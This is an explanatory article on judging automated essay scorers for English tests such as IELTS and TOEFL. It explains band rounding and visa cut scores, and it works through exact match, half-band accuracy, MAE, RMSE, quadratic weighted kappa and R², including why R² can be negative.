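# Judging automated essay scorers for high-stakes English tests: exact band match, half-band accuracy, average error and R²

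## English test bands and the programs that score essays

An automated essay scorer is a program designed to give an essay the same score a trained human marker would. Some test companies use such programs in English exams whose results help decide university places, jobs and visas. Other developers offer them as practice tools for people preparing for those exams. The usual way to judge a scorer is to run it on essays that human examiners have already marked and compare the two sets of scores.

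How much a gap between the two scores matters depends on the scale, on how an examiner's marks are turned into the reported result, and on how a university or immigration office uses that result. We start with IELTS, the International English Language Testing System, because many practice tools try to imitate it.

### The IELTS writing test

The British Council, the education company IDP and Cambridge University Press & Assessment jointly own IELTS. The exam has four sections (Listening, Reading, Writing and Speaking), and candidates receive a band for each, from 0 to 9 in half-band steps. Band 5 officially denotes a "modest" user of English, band 6 a "competent" user, band 7 a "good" user and band 8 a "very good" user. Listening and Reading have 40 questions each, with one mark per correct answer. Writing has no answer key, so its band depends on an examiner's judgement.

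Candidates write two pieces. Task 1 asks for at least 150 words in about 20 minutes: a description of a chart, graph or diagram in the Academic version of the test, a letter in the General Training version. Task 2 is a formal essay of at least 250 words in about 40 minutes, responding to a point of view, argument or problem. Examiners judge each piece on four criteria:

- Task achievement (Task 1) or task response (Task 2): whether the writing does what the question asks, and in Task 2 how well it develops an argument.
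- Coherence and cohesion: the order of ideas and the links between them.
- Lexical resource: range and accuracy of vocabulary.
- Grammatical range and accuracy.

Examiners use short descriptors of each band. For grammar, the British Council's *How is IELTS Assessed?* places an essay with a limited range of structures and frequent errors at band 5. An essay with a mix of simple and complex sentences and some errors earns band 6, and one with frequent error-free sentences and a variety of complex structures earns band 7. Two careful people can interpret words like "some" and "frequent" differently.

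The four criteria count equally, so the score for a task is their plain average. Task 2 then counts twice as much as Task 1, according to IELTS, which gives:

Writing band = (Task 1 + 2 × Task 2) ÷ 3, to the nearest half band

Suppose a candidate gets 6 on all four criteria in Task 1, and 6, 6, 7 and 6 in Task 2. The task scores are 6.0 and 6.25, the weighted average is 6.17, and the writing band is 6.0. If the examiner gives one more 7 in Task 2, that task's score rises to 6.5, the weighted average to 6.33, and the writing band to 6.5. A one-band change on one criterion moves the weighted average by only a sixth of a band in Task 2 and a twelfth in Task 1, but near a rounding point that is enough to change the writing band by half a band.

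IDP's published rule for Writing is to round to "the nearest half band", which does not settle an average of exactly 6.25, midway between two bands. The overall band is the average of the four section bands, and its rule does cover such cases. An average ending in .25 goes up to the next half band, and one ending in .75 goes up to the next whole band. Developers who also apply that rule to the Writing band are making a reasonable assumption.

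A candidate's overall band can be well above their Writing score. In one official example, a candidate with 6.5 in Listening, 6.5 in Reading, 5.0 in Writing and 7.0 in Speaking averages 6.25, which rounds to an overall 6.5, a band and a half above the Writing score. If the Writing score were half a band lower, the average would be 6.125 and the overall band would be 6.0.

Two to four certified examiners mark each candidate's writing. IDP requires them to have a teaching qualification and extensive teaching experience, and it reviews their marking regularly. In a review of the writing scales, IELTS (2023) reported a 2019 survey of 436 examiners. On task response, only 37% felt confident applying band 9 and 44% band 8, compared with 64% to 84% for most of the other bands. The IELTS partners reworded the descriptors partly for this reason, and examiners have used the new wording since May 2023.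 Essays marked before then were scored using the older wording, which matters for anyone testing a program on old IELTS essays.

A program that scores one Task 2 essay estimates that task's score, which makes up two thirds of the writing band and a sixth of the average used to set the overall band. Practice tools that report "your IELTS writing band" for a single Task 2 essay leave out Task 1.

### Other scales, and what hangs on a score

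The main competitors of IELTS report scores on different scales. In January 2026, ETS introduced a scale from 1 to 6 in half-point steps for its TOEFL iBT test, replacing the old total of 0 to 120. The new scale follows the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which sorts language ability into six levels from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. For instance, a TOEFL score of 4 marks the start of level B2 in every section. In *A banded score scale for the TOEFL iBT test*, Papageorgiou, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the new scale is coarser. They defend it by arguing that universities mostly check whether a score meets a minimum and rarely give credit for scoring above it.

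PTE Academic, from the education company Pearson, runs from 10 to 90, and the Duolingo English Test from 10 to 160 in steps of 5. The providers publish their own comparisons with IELTS, here for the overall score:

| Test | Scale | Matches IELTS 6.0 | Matches IELTS 6.5 | Matches IELTS 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL iBT | 1–6 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| PTE Academic | 10–90 | 47 | 55 | 63 |
| Duolingo English Test | 10–160 | 105–115 | 120–125 | 130–135 |

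The PTE figures, from Pearson's *PTE Academic scoring*, are the lowest scores for each band. The Duolingo ranges come from Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026*, which still uses TOEFL's old 0–120 scale to compare the two tests. Half an IELTS band in this region is worth 8 PTE points, or 10 to 15 Duolingo points, so an average scoring error of "half a point" can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. Even TOEFL and IELTS half steps differ in size, since the TOEFL scale has 10 of them from bottom to top and the IELTS scale has 18.

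A cut score is the minimum score that a university, employer or immigration authority requires. Universities set their own, often course by course. Immigration rules are more uniform and can change abruptly. Applicants for the United Kingdom's Skilled Worker visa, the main route for people with a job offer, now need level B2 if they rely on a language test. IELTS equates B2 with at least 5.5 in each of its four sections. New applicants previously needed only B1, which IELTS equated with 4.0 in each section in an earlier version of its guidance, so the required writing band has risen by 1.5. B1 is still enough for people who were already on the route before 8 January 2026 and are only extending their stay. Scotland's Migration Service also lists B2 as the requirement for a degree-level student visa.

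The Skilled Worker minimum applies to each section separately, so a strong overall result does not make up for a weak essay. Someone with 7.0 in Listening, Reading and Speaking and 5.0 in Writing has an overall band of 6.5 but misses the visa requirement by half a band in Writing. Errors of about that size determine how well essay scorers do on benchmarks.

### How a program turns an essay into a number

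Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut who had taught high school English, began developing an essay-scoring program called Project Essay Grade in late 1964 and published results in 1968. Computing was too expensive for anyone to use it at scale, and Page largely put the work aside for two decades. Commercial systems followed in the late 1990s, including e-rater, which ETS began using in February 1999. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a public competition to predict the human scores of thousands of student essays, written to eight prompts. The findings of a companion trial of nine commercial systems are still disputed. Its investigators reported that the programs were as reliable as human markers. Critics replied that, in four of the eight sets of essays, the reference score was the higher of the two human scores whenever the markers disagreed, which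 favoured programs that scored generously. Much of the research now uses neural networks, and general-purpose language models have made it possible to build a scorer in an afternoon.

Four kinds of scorer are in circulation, and they arrive at a number in quite different ways.

With **hand-written rules**, a programmer decides which features of an essay count and by how much. An invented set of rules might start each essay at band 5, add half a band if it passes 250 words, add another half for six or more linking phrases, and subtract half for more than ten spelling mistakes. The program needs no marked essays, and anyone can see why it produced a given score. But the point values are the programmer's guesses, and a candidate who learns the rules can raise their score by repeating linking words such as "furthermore".

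**Regression on measured features.** Page's program worked this way, and so did many of its successors. The software measures properties of the text, such as its length, the number of subordinate clauses, the rate of errors and the rarity of the vocabulary. A statistical procedure then replaces the programmer's guesses with weights calculated from essays that humans have scored. In the simplest version, linear regression, it picks the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and human scores add up to as little as possible. With two features the result might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

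Predicted band = 4.0 + 0.008 × words − 0.2 × errors per 100 words

An essay of 280 words with four errors per 100 words scores 5.44, which rounds to 5.5. The features are mostly proxies for writing quality. Length predicts the score because good writers tend to write more in 40 minutes, although no IELTS descriptor rewards length itself. A scorer of this type can therefore be accurate on ordinary essays but badly wrong on padded ones.

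A **fine-tuned transformer with a regression head** scores essays using a transformer, a type of neural network that developers first train on large amounts of text, typically by having it predict missing or upcoming words. The transformer splits an essay into short pieces called tokens and represents each as a list of numbers, which it adjusts layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. The developer condenses the output into one list of several hundred numbers for the whole essay and adds a small final layer, the regression head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training makes many passes through human-marked essays, adjusting the head, and usually the transformer too, to reduce the squared error between the predicted and human scores. Developers do not choose the features the network uses and cannot easily list them. A network trained on too few essays,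 or on essays about a handful of topics, may pick up patterns that do not carry over to new essays.

To score essays with a **prompted large language model**, the developer gives a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude the essay question, the band descriptors, the essay and perhaps a few marked examples, and asks for a band. The model generates its answer as text, and ordinary code extracts the number. This method takes no training and usually produces a written justification, which is useful in a practice tool. However, the score can change with the wording of the instructions, and the same essay submitted twice may get two different bands. *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Huang, Palermo, Liu and He, 2025) covers 29 studies of language models as essay scorers, by prompting as well as by fine-tuning. It concludes that the models can approximate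 human scores, but that questions of fairness and validity remain largely unaddressed.

The most important difference between scoring programs for benchmarking is whether they have been calibrated to examiners' marks. Regression and fine-tuning both fit a scorer to human scores, so on essays similar to its training essays its average should be close to the examiners' average, even if it has other faults. Hand-written rules have no such calibration, and a prompted model has only a weak form of it, from the descriptors and any examples in the prompt. Either can rank essays sensibly and still mark every one a band too low.

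### What the score is for

The same program can be used for very different purposes. In a practice tool, its score has no official standing and doesn't affect the exam itself. But a wrong score may still lead a learner to take an expensive exam too early, or to keep studying for months when they were already ready.

A test provider can also use a program to check a human marker, whose score is the one that counts. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, a second person marks the essay. A false alarm adds one extra reading. A mistake that the program and the marker both make is more serious, because nobody then checks the essay again.

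In a third arrangement, the program and a human both mark the essay, their scores are combined, and a second human settles large disagreements. If the test takes a simple average of the two scores, a one-band error by the program shifts the result by half a band.

When a program is the only marker, no second score offsets its errors. Duolingo uses AI to score every answer on its test. Pearson does nearly the same with PTE Academic, though human experts review some responses before the automated score becomes final. Human examiners mark IELTS Writing. An accuracy figure that is adequate for a practice website may be too low for a program whose scores go directly to a visa office.

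## Counting exact matches, near misses and average error

Nearly every published accuracy figure for an essay scorer starts from the same subtraction: the program's score minus the reference score, which is the human score that the tester treats as correct. The figures differ in what happens to those differences afterwards. Here are ten invented essays, marked on the IELTS scale:

| Essay | Reference | Program | Difference |
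|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| E | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| F | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| G | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| H | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| I | 7.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| J | 8.5 | 7.0 | −1.5 |

Five common figures summarise the last column:

- Exact match is the share of essays for which the program and the reference give the same band. That happens for B, C and E, so exact match is 30%.
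- Half-band accuracy is the share for which the two scores differ by no more than half a band. It includes the exact matches. A, D, F, G and I join them, which makes 80%.
- One-band accuracy allows a difference of up to a whole band. H now counts too: 90%.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The ten differences add up to 5.0 bands, so the MAE is 0.50.
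- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference. The squares add up to 4.5, their average is 0.45, and the square root of that is 0.67.

Squaring gives large errors more weight. Essay J accounts for 30% of the total absolute error but half of the total squared error. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and a wide gap between them means the scorer was far off on a few essays.

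Very different scorers can have the same MAE. Suppose one program misses every essay by half a band, while another gets three essays in four exactly right and misses the fourth by two bands. Both have an MAE of 0.5, but the first has 0% exact matches and 100% half-band accuracy, while the second has 75% for both. Their RMSEs are 0.5 and 1.0. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, simulated the second kind of program by moving a quarter of the scores on a five-point scale by two points. They argue that, other things being equal, many small errors are preferable to a few large ones. For a candidate who needs a 6.5, a two-band error is worse than a half-band error, though even a half-band error can put the score below the requirement.

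### A scorer that never reads the essay

These figures mean little until we know what a program with no ability could score. The simplest baseline is a dummy scorer that gives every essay the same band. For the ten essays above, the obvious choice is 6.5, which is the most common reference score as well as the median and mean.

| Figure | Program | Always 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30% | 30% |
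| Half-band accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| One-band accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| MAE | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| RMSE | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The program does no better than the dummy on exact matches. It is ahead on the other four figures, but its one-band accuracy of 90% looks much less impressive when the dummy reaches 80% without using the essay text.

Ten essays are too few to show what a constant guess typically achieves. The next table (own calculation) shows how well awarding everyone 6.5 would work at two spreads of ability, if reference scores follow a normal curve centred on 6.5 and examiners report them in half bands.

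| Standard deviation of reference scores | Exact match | Within half a band | Within one band | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 band | 20% | 55% | 79% | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 0.7 band | 28% | 72% | 93% | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Both rows use the same dummy scorer on different essays. If most people in a test set score near 6.5, a developer could truthfully advertise "90% within one band" for a program that does worse than the dummy scorer. A dummy scorer can look even better on research datasets, where giving every essay the average or most frequent score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more, according to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021).

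The best constant score to give every essay depends on the measure. The most common band gives the most exact matches, the median gives the lowest MAE, and the mean gives the lowest RMSE. These can be three different numbers when the scores are lopsided, so a strict tester would compare the program with the best constant for each measure.

### What rounding does

Many scorers produce decimals, so a regression head might output 6.74 for an essay that an examiner scored 6.0. That prediction is 0.74 too high and fails the half-band test, but rounding it to the nearest half band gives 6.5, which passes. Rounding effectively widens the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.75 of a band.

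The gain is large. Take a scorer whose errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, with an RMSE of 0.835 (own calculation):

| Figure | Unrounded predictions | Rounded to half bands |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | practically 0% | 24% |
| Half-band accuracy | 45% | 63% |
| One-band accuracy | 77% | 87% |
| MAE | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| RMSE | 0.835 | 0.847 |

Rounding adds 18 percentage points to half-band accuracy without making the scorer any better at judging essays. The MAE barely changes, and the RMSE gets slightly worse. Both ways of counting are valid. IELTS candidates receive half bands, so the rounded figure describes what a user of a practice tool would see, while the unrounded figure is closer to describing the model. But a rounded 63% from one developer and an unrounded 45% from another don't show that the first has the better program.

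A program that always rounds down to the next half band lowers its average score by about a quarter of a band, which could make an otherwise well-calibrated scorer look harsh.

### How many steps the scale has

IELTS has 19 possible bands, so many wrong scores would still fail a "within one band" test. On a three-level scale, a scorer that always chooses the middle level would pass the equivalent test every time, because it can never be more than one level off.

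Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a fine-tuned language model on 12,100 TOEFL essays for which ETS has released only three levels: low, medium and high. ETS placed 54.3% of them in the medium level, so a dummy scorer that called every essay "medium" would get 54.3% exact matches and 100% within one level (own calculation). Gayed's model got 77.8% exact matches, clearly better than the dummy, but 99.98% within one level, which is slightly worse. On a three-level scale, the percentage within one level therefore can't show whether a scorer is any good.

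Coarse levels also change what counts as a match. The medium level covers original scores from 2.5 to 3.5, so a program can be a full point off and still match exactly. But if it gives 2.5 where the raters gave 2.0, it counts as wrong despite being only half a point off, because 2.0 falls in the low level.

Researchers often report "adjacent agreement", but its meaning depends on the scale's unit. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for an ETS toolkit that evaluates scoring programs, counts two scores as adjacent if they differ by 1 or less. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) defines the measure without fixing a tolerance, then also uses 1. A tolerance of 1 covers two half-band steps in either direction on IELTS, but would allow only exact matches on Duolingo's scale, which has steps of 5.

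### Chance agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

A constant guess shows how well a program can do without reading the essays. Two unrelated sets of scores would also match sometimes by chance. In the ten-essay table, the examiner gave band 6.0 to 20% of the essays and the program gave it to 30%. If their scores were unrelated, both would give 6.0 to the same essay 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). Bands 5.5, 6.5 and 7.0 add 3% each, for a total chance agreement of 15%.

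Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance a program covers:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the ten essays, kappa is (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85, or 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. This version of kappa treats a half-band miss and a three-band miss as equally bad.

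Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fixes that by penalising each disagreement by its square. It has become the standard figure in research on essay scoring. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the usual formula:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that the human scored i and the program scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if the scores were unrelated, calculated as in the 6% example. N is the number of levels on the scale. The factor (N − 1)² appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) prints (N + 1)² instead, which gives the same result.

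With that term gone, the formula has a simple meaning. The top of the fraction is the average squared difference between program and reference. The bottom is what that average would be, on average, if someone shuffled the program's scores at random among the essays. RSMTool's version of the formula makes the bottom easy to calculate: add the variance of the human scores, the variance of the program's scores and the squared difference between the two averages. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

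For the ten essays, the human variance is 0.90 and the program's is 0.36. The averages are 6.5 and 6.2, and the square of that gap is 0.09. These add up to 1.35. The actual average squared difference was 0.45, so:

QWK = 1 − 0.45 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

If a dummy gives every essay the same band, shuffling its scores changes nothing. The fraction is therefore 1 and QWK is 0, whichever band the dummy uses and however many exact matches it gets. This is QWK's main advantage over the percentages. QWK also falls when a program's scores are consistently too high or too low. Correlation doesn't, so a program that marks every essay exactly two bands low still has a correlation of 1.

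But such an error may lower QWK only slightly. Suppose another program marks each of the ten essays exactly half a band too low. It would have no exact matches, and the wrong bands could matter a good deal to someone applying for a visa. Its QWK would still be 0.88 (own calculation), well above the 0.67 of the program in the table, because the penalty for a constant half-band error, 0.25, is small compared with the spread of the essays' scores.

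That spread affects QWK in other ways too. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. One rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, another scores them 2, 1 and 3, and QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.79 (the paper prints 0.78), although the disagreements are the same. A test set with a few very weak and very strong essays therefore tends to produce a higher QWK than one full of 6s and 6.5s.

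The number of steps on the score scale also affects agreement figures. Doewes and colleagues trained automated scorers on essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition, each scored by two human markers, and compared ways of combining the two scores. On one essay question, QWK was 0.675 when they used the average of the two scores and 0.702 when they used the sum. Doubling every score doesn't change QWK, so the most likely explanation is that rounding the averages loses half-steps that the sums keep. Unweighted kappa fell from 0.515 with the average to 0.324 with the sum, because exact matches are harder to get on a finer scale.

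The move from 0.675 to 0.702 matters because 0.70 is the usual pass mark. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace this threshold to a 2012 framework and explain that a correlation of about 0.7 means the program accounts for roughly half of the variance in the scores. They also found a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the human and automated averages. However, the result for that item was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect, on a measure of how well the program predicted the average score that many human markers would give.

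Verbal labels for QWK do not help much. The program that gave all ten candidates the wrong band still has "almost perfect" agreement on the scale in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), which uses that label for values from 0.80 upwards. The labels also vary between papers. *Beyond Holistic Scores* calls agreement "substantial" from 0.60, while *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders* uses the word for values above 0.70.

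Some researchers want to abandon kappa, mainly because it can be low when agreement is high. Yannakoudakis and Cummins illustrate this with a program that makes pass/fail decisions on two sets of 100 essays and agrees with the examiners on 80 essays in each. In the first set, half of the essays deserve a pass, and kappa is 0.60. In the second, 80 deserve a pass, and kappa falls to 0.49. Yannakoudakis and Cummins see no good reason for the drop.

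A constant guess that every essay passes would be right for 50 essays in the first set and 80 in the second (own calculation). The program is no more accurate than that guess on the second set, so a lower score there seems fair.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend instead the statistician Kilem Gwet's agreement coefficient, AC, which assumes that less of the agreement is due to chance. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, also favour variants of AC, after finding conditions in which QWK is unstable or misleading. AC is steadier in the pass/fail example, at 0.60 for the first set and 0.67 for the second. But the rubber stamp, which gives every essay the same result, would beat the real program on the second set with an AC of 0.76 (own calculation). AC may be better for comparing results across datasets, but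 evaluators still need to report the score of a constant guess beside it.

### What to print beside a percentage

Most of the problems above go away if the developer publishes one table, with a row for each human score, a column for each program score and the number of essays in each cell. Gayed's paper includes one, and anyone can use it to recompute the QWK of 0.702 or work out what a constant guess would get. Doewes and colleagues likewise advise looking at this table before accepting a scorer on its QWK. A developer who quotes "85% accuracy" without it should at least state:

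- The tolerance, in units of the scale: "within 0.5 band", say, and not "adjacent" or "accurate".
- The scale, the size of its steps and how many essays the examiners placed at each one.
- What the program scored: a single Task 2 essay, for example, or both tasks.
- Whether the predictions were decimals or rounded scores, and which rounding rule applied. The same goes for reference scores that average two markers. This affects QWK too: RSMTool rounded decimal predictions before computing it up to version 6 and stopped doing so in version 7, so the same scorer can get two different values.
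- Any clipping, which means pulling predictions that fall off the end of the scale back to its highest or lowest score. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, for example, both rounds and clips before computing QWK, and says so.
- The same percentage for a constant guess on the same essays, and the band it used.
- The MAE and RMSE, along with the average human score and the average program score.

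## What R² measures and why it can be negative

An RMSE of 0.67 bands is hard to judge without the RMSE of a constant guess beside it. R², the coefficient of determination, puts the two into one number. It uses average squared errors, which are RMSEs before the square root:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the program) ÷ (average squared error of giving every essay the average reference score)

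For any constant guess, the average squared error is the variance of the reference scores plus the squared difference between the guess and the average reference score. That difference is zero when the guess is the average, so the denominator of the fraction is the variance.

For the ten invented essays, the program's average squared error was 0.45 and the variance of the reference scores was 0.90, so R² is 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.50. The program has half the average squared error of guessing 6.5 for every essay. An R² of 0.50 makes the program sound better than it is, since the RMSE is only 29% lower, at 0.67 instead of 0.95.

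A perfect scorer gets an R² of 1, and a scorer that gives every essay the average reference score gets 0. A program whose squared errors add up to more than the second scorer's gets a negative value. This is possible because R², despite its name, is not the square of another number in this formula. It has no lower limit because the program's errors can grow while the variance of the reference scores stays the same. If a bug made the program return band 0 for all ten essays, R² would be −47.

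### Two figures with the same name

The common description of R² as the "share of variance explained", a number between 0 and 1, holds when a least-squares regression line is judged on the same data it was fitted to. Least squares picks the intercept and slope with the smallest squared error. A flat line at the average is one of the options, so the fitted line can't have a larger squared error than the average. In this case R² also equals r², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes.

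On new essays, R² can be negative and need not equal r², the squared correlation. Tipton (2026) explains in *Designing for Prediction* that the two are equal because of the equations that define a least-squares fit, and that the equality fails as soon as the model predicts a case it was not fitted to. In Tipton's simulations, R² on held-out cases ranged from 0.89 down to −29, with the lowest values coming from models with nearly as many predictors as observations. Similarly, a regression-based essay scorer with 90 text features and 100 training essays would make tiny errors on the training essays but could make enormous ones on new essays. Hand-written rules and prompted language models are not fitted by least squares, so their R² can be negative on any set of essays.

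The squared correlation, r², can't be negative, and it ignores some serious errors. If a program marks each of the ten essays exactly two bands low, r² is 1 but R² is −3.4. A program that ranks essays almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.8, gets an r² of 0.64.

If a developer plots program scores against examiner scores in a spreadsheet and adds a straight trendline, the "R²" on the chart is r². It describes how well the program would do after the best possible linear correction, fitted to the same examiner scores it is supposed to predict. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) avoids this confusion by following its field's convention of using Q² for the version that can be negative. Essay scoring has no such convention. RSMTool uses the squared-error version for its R², but a figure on a product page could be either, and the seller should say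 which.

### Ranking, spread and average

Three properties of a scorer determine its R²:

- r is the correlation between program and reference scores. It measures how well the program orders the essays, and how regular the spacing is.
- k is the standard deviation of the program's scores divided by that of the reference scores. A program that spreads its scores as widely as the examiners has a k of 1, and a constant guess has a k of 0.
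- b is the program's average minus the reference average, divided by the standard deviation of the reference scores. A negative b means severity. RSMTool reports this figure as the "standardized mean difference".

The formula takes only a few lines of algebra. The average squared error equals the squared gap between the two averages plus the variance of the differences between program and reference. That variance is the program's variance, plus the reference variance, minus twice the product of r and the two standard deviations. Dividing everything by the reference variance gives:

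Average squared error ÷ reference variance = b² + k² + 1 − 2rk

Subtracting this from 1 leaves R² = 2rk − k² − b², and since 2rk − k² is the same as r² − (r − k)²:

R² = r² − (r − k)² − b²

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1988 as a way to judge weather forecasts against the climate average. Forecasters still use it, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires forecasting centres to report the parts alongside the total. Casabianca and colleagues give the same formula for automated essay scores, but replace the observed human score with the average that many markers would give.

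The first term, r², is the highest R² the program could reach if we corrected its average and its spread. The other two terms are penalties for getting those wrong. For the ten essays, r is 0.79, k is 0.63 and b is −0.32, so:

R² = 0.625 − 0.025 − 0.100 = 0.50

Marking 0.3 of a band too low on average costs this program four times as much as its narrow spread.

The spread penalty disappears when k equals r, not when the program uses the scale as widely as examiners do (k = 1). A program with a correlation of 0.7 is often wrong about which essays are exceptional. If it rates an essay one standard deviation above its own average, the examiner's score will typically be only 0.7 of a standard deviation above theirs, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is closer to the middle. Tipton describes this using the calibration slope, which is r ÷ k here. A slope of 1 means the spread is right,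 a lower slope means the scores are too spread out, and a higher one means they are too bunched.

The same R² value can come from very different faults. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020), a study of river models, reports that a value of 0.80 on a hydrological measure with the same formula could reflect a large bias, a moderate error in variability or a small error in correlation. In essay scoring, an R² of 0.80 could come from a program with perfect ranking and spread that marks everyone 0.45 standard deviations too low, an unbiased program with perfect ranking but only 55% of the human spread, or an unbiased program with a human-like spread and a correlation of 0.9 (own calculation).

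By the same formula, R² turns negative if the spread is ideal but the average error, in units of the human spread, is larger than the correlation r. If the average is right, R² turns negative once k is more than twice r.

### Three scorers with a poor R²

The following scorers are invented, and the figures come from the formula.

| Scorer | r | k | b | R² | R² after correcting the average | R² after correcting average and spread | QWK |
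|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.7 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Weak ranking, human-like spread | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Compressed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

**The severe scorer** is quite good at telling essays apart. If scores follow a normal curve, its correlation of 0.7 means that it puts about three in four randomly chosen pairs of essays in the right order. But it marks 0.9 standard deviations too low, which is 0.9 of a band if the human standard deviation is one band. This incurs a penalty of 0.81, which lowers R² to −0.41. Adding 0.9 standard deviations to every score would raise R² to 0.40 without retraining.

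**Weak ranking with a human-like spread** can make R² negative. Such a program gives 5s and 8s about as often as an examiner does, but too often to the wrong test takers. With k at 1 and b at 0, the formula reduces to R² = 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below 0.5. The World Meteorological Organization's manual gives the same approximate threshold for weather forecasts.

A program that drew scores at random from the examiners' own distribution would have an r of 0 and an R² of −1. RSMTool's documentation describes a value of 0 on a closely related measure as "random prediction". This is misleading, because giving every essay the average score produces a 0, and random scores with a human-like spread do much worse.

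Pulling the weak ranker's scores towards the average, until their spread is 0.4 of the examiners', raises R² to 0.16, the highest value rescaling can achieve. Nearly every candidate would then get a score within one band of the average, which is appropriate because the program's scores only weakly predict the examiners'.

**The compressed scorer** produces scores with one tenth of the examiners' spread, so almost every essay gets the same band after rounding. Its R² is near zero because it is nearly a constant guess, and even a perfect correlation would raise it to only 0.19.

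A developer choosing which of these programs to improve should start with the severe one, even though it has the lowest R² and the compressed one has the highest. QWK puts the two in the opposite order. R² is the better guide to the current scores because candidates receive the severe bands uncorrected, but the correlation is the better guide to how accurate the program could be after correction.

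So a strongly negative R² is often a sign that the program marks too severely. A program with the right average, a spread no wider than the examiners' and a correlation of at least zero can't have an R² below −1, or below −0.36 if its spread is 0.6 of theirs. A lower R² means that the average is off, the scores are too widely spread or the ranking is backwards, and the average is the easiest of these to check. An R² near zero more often means that the program's scores contain little information about the essays, but it doesn't prove this. For example, a program with r and k both at 0.7 that marks 0.7 standard deviations too low has an R² of zero, and correcting its average would raise it to 0.49.

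### Correcting severity and compression

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines severity as a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference, so an accurate program will look severe if the reference scores are too generous. The study used Portuguese practice essays with scores from online correction platforms. Its claims about which language models are stricter than others don't depend on those scores being right, but claims that a model is stricter than "the human standard" do.

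Language models often mark low. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models tended to score below human raters, mainly because they were consistently stricter. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6, with more mixed results. Twelve of the models scored too low on average, and the models' average errors ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 points.

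Rangel and Davalos don't report R², but their figures show that it was negative for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model and the most severe scorer in the group. The model matched the human score on 36% of essays and missed by two or more points on 17.9%, so it missed the remaining 46% by one point. Its average squared error was therefore at least 0.46 × 1 + 0.179 × 4, or about 1.18. The variance of the human scores was 1.13, so R² was −0.04 or lower (own calculation).

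If we assume that the spread of this model's scores was near the group's median, 0.62 of the human spread, its QWK of 0.268 implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 and an R² of roughly −0.17. Adding 0.49 to every score to correct for the model's severity would raise R² to 0.04, and the best possible rescaling would raise it to 0.12. On this estimate, severity made R² negative, but the model would still be a poor scorer without it.

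All 18 models compressed their scores toward the middle of the scale. Essays that humans scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that humans scored 1 got 2.15. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't reduce this compression. Kimi-K2.6 also compressed its scores, but its average error was only −0.01 because its high scores for weak essays cancelled out its low scores for strong ones.

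Training on squared error should produce some compression, since it pushes k towards r. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (Jawad, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 analysis showing that river models trained this way understate how much a river's flow varies, and so underestimate flood peaks. An essay scorer trained this way would likewise tend to score band 8 essays too low.

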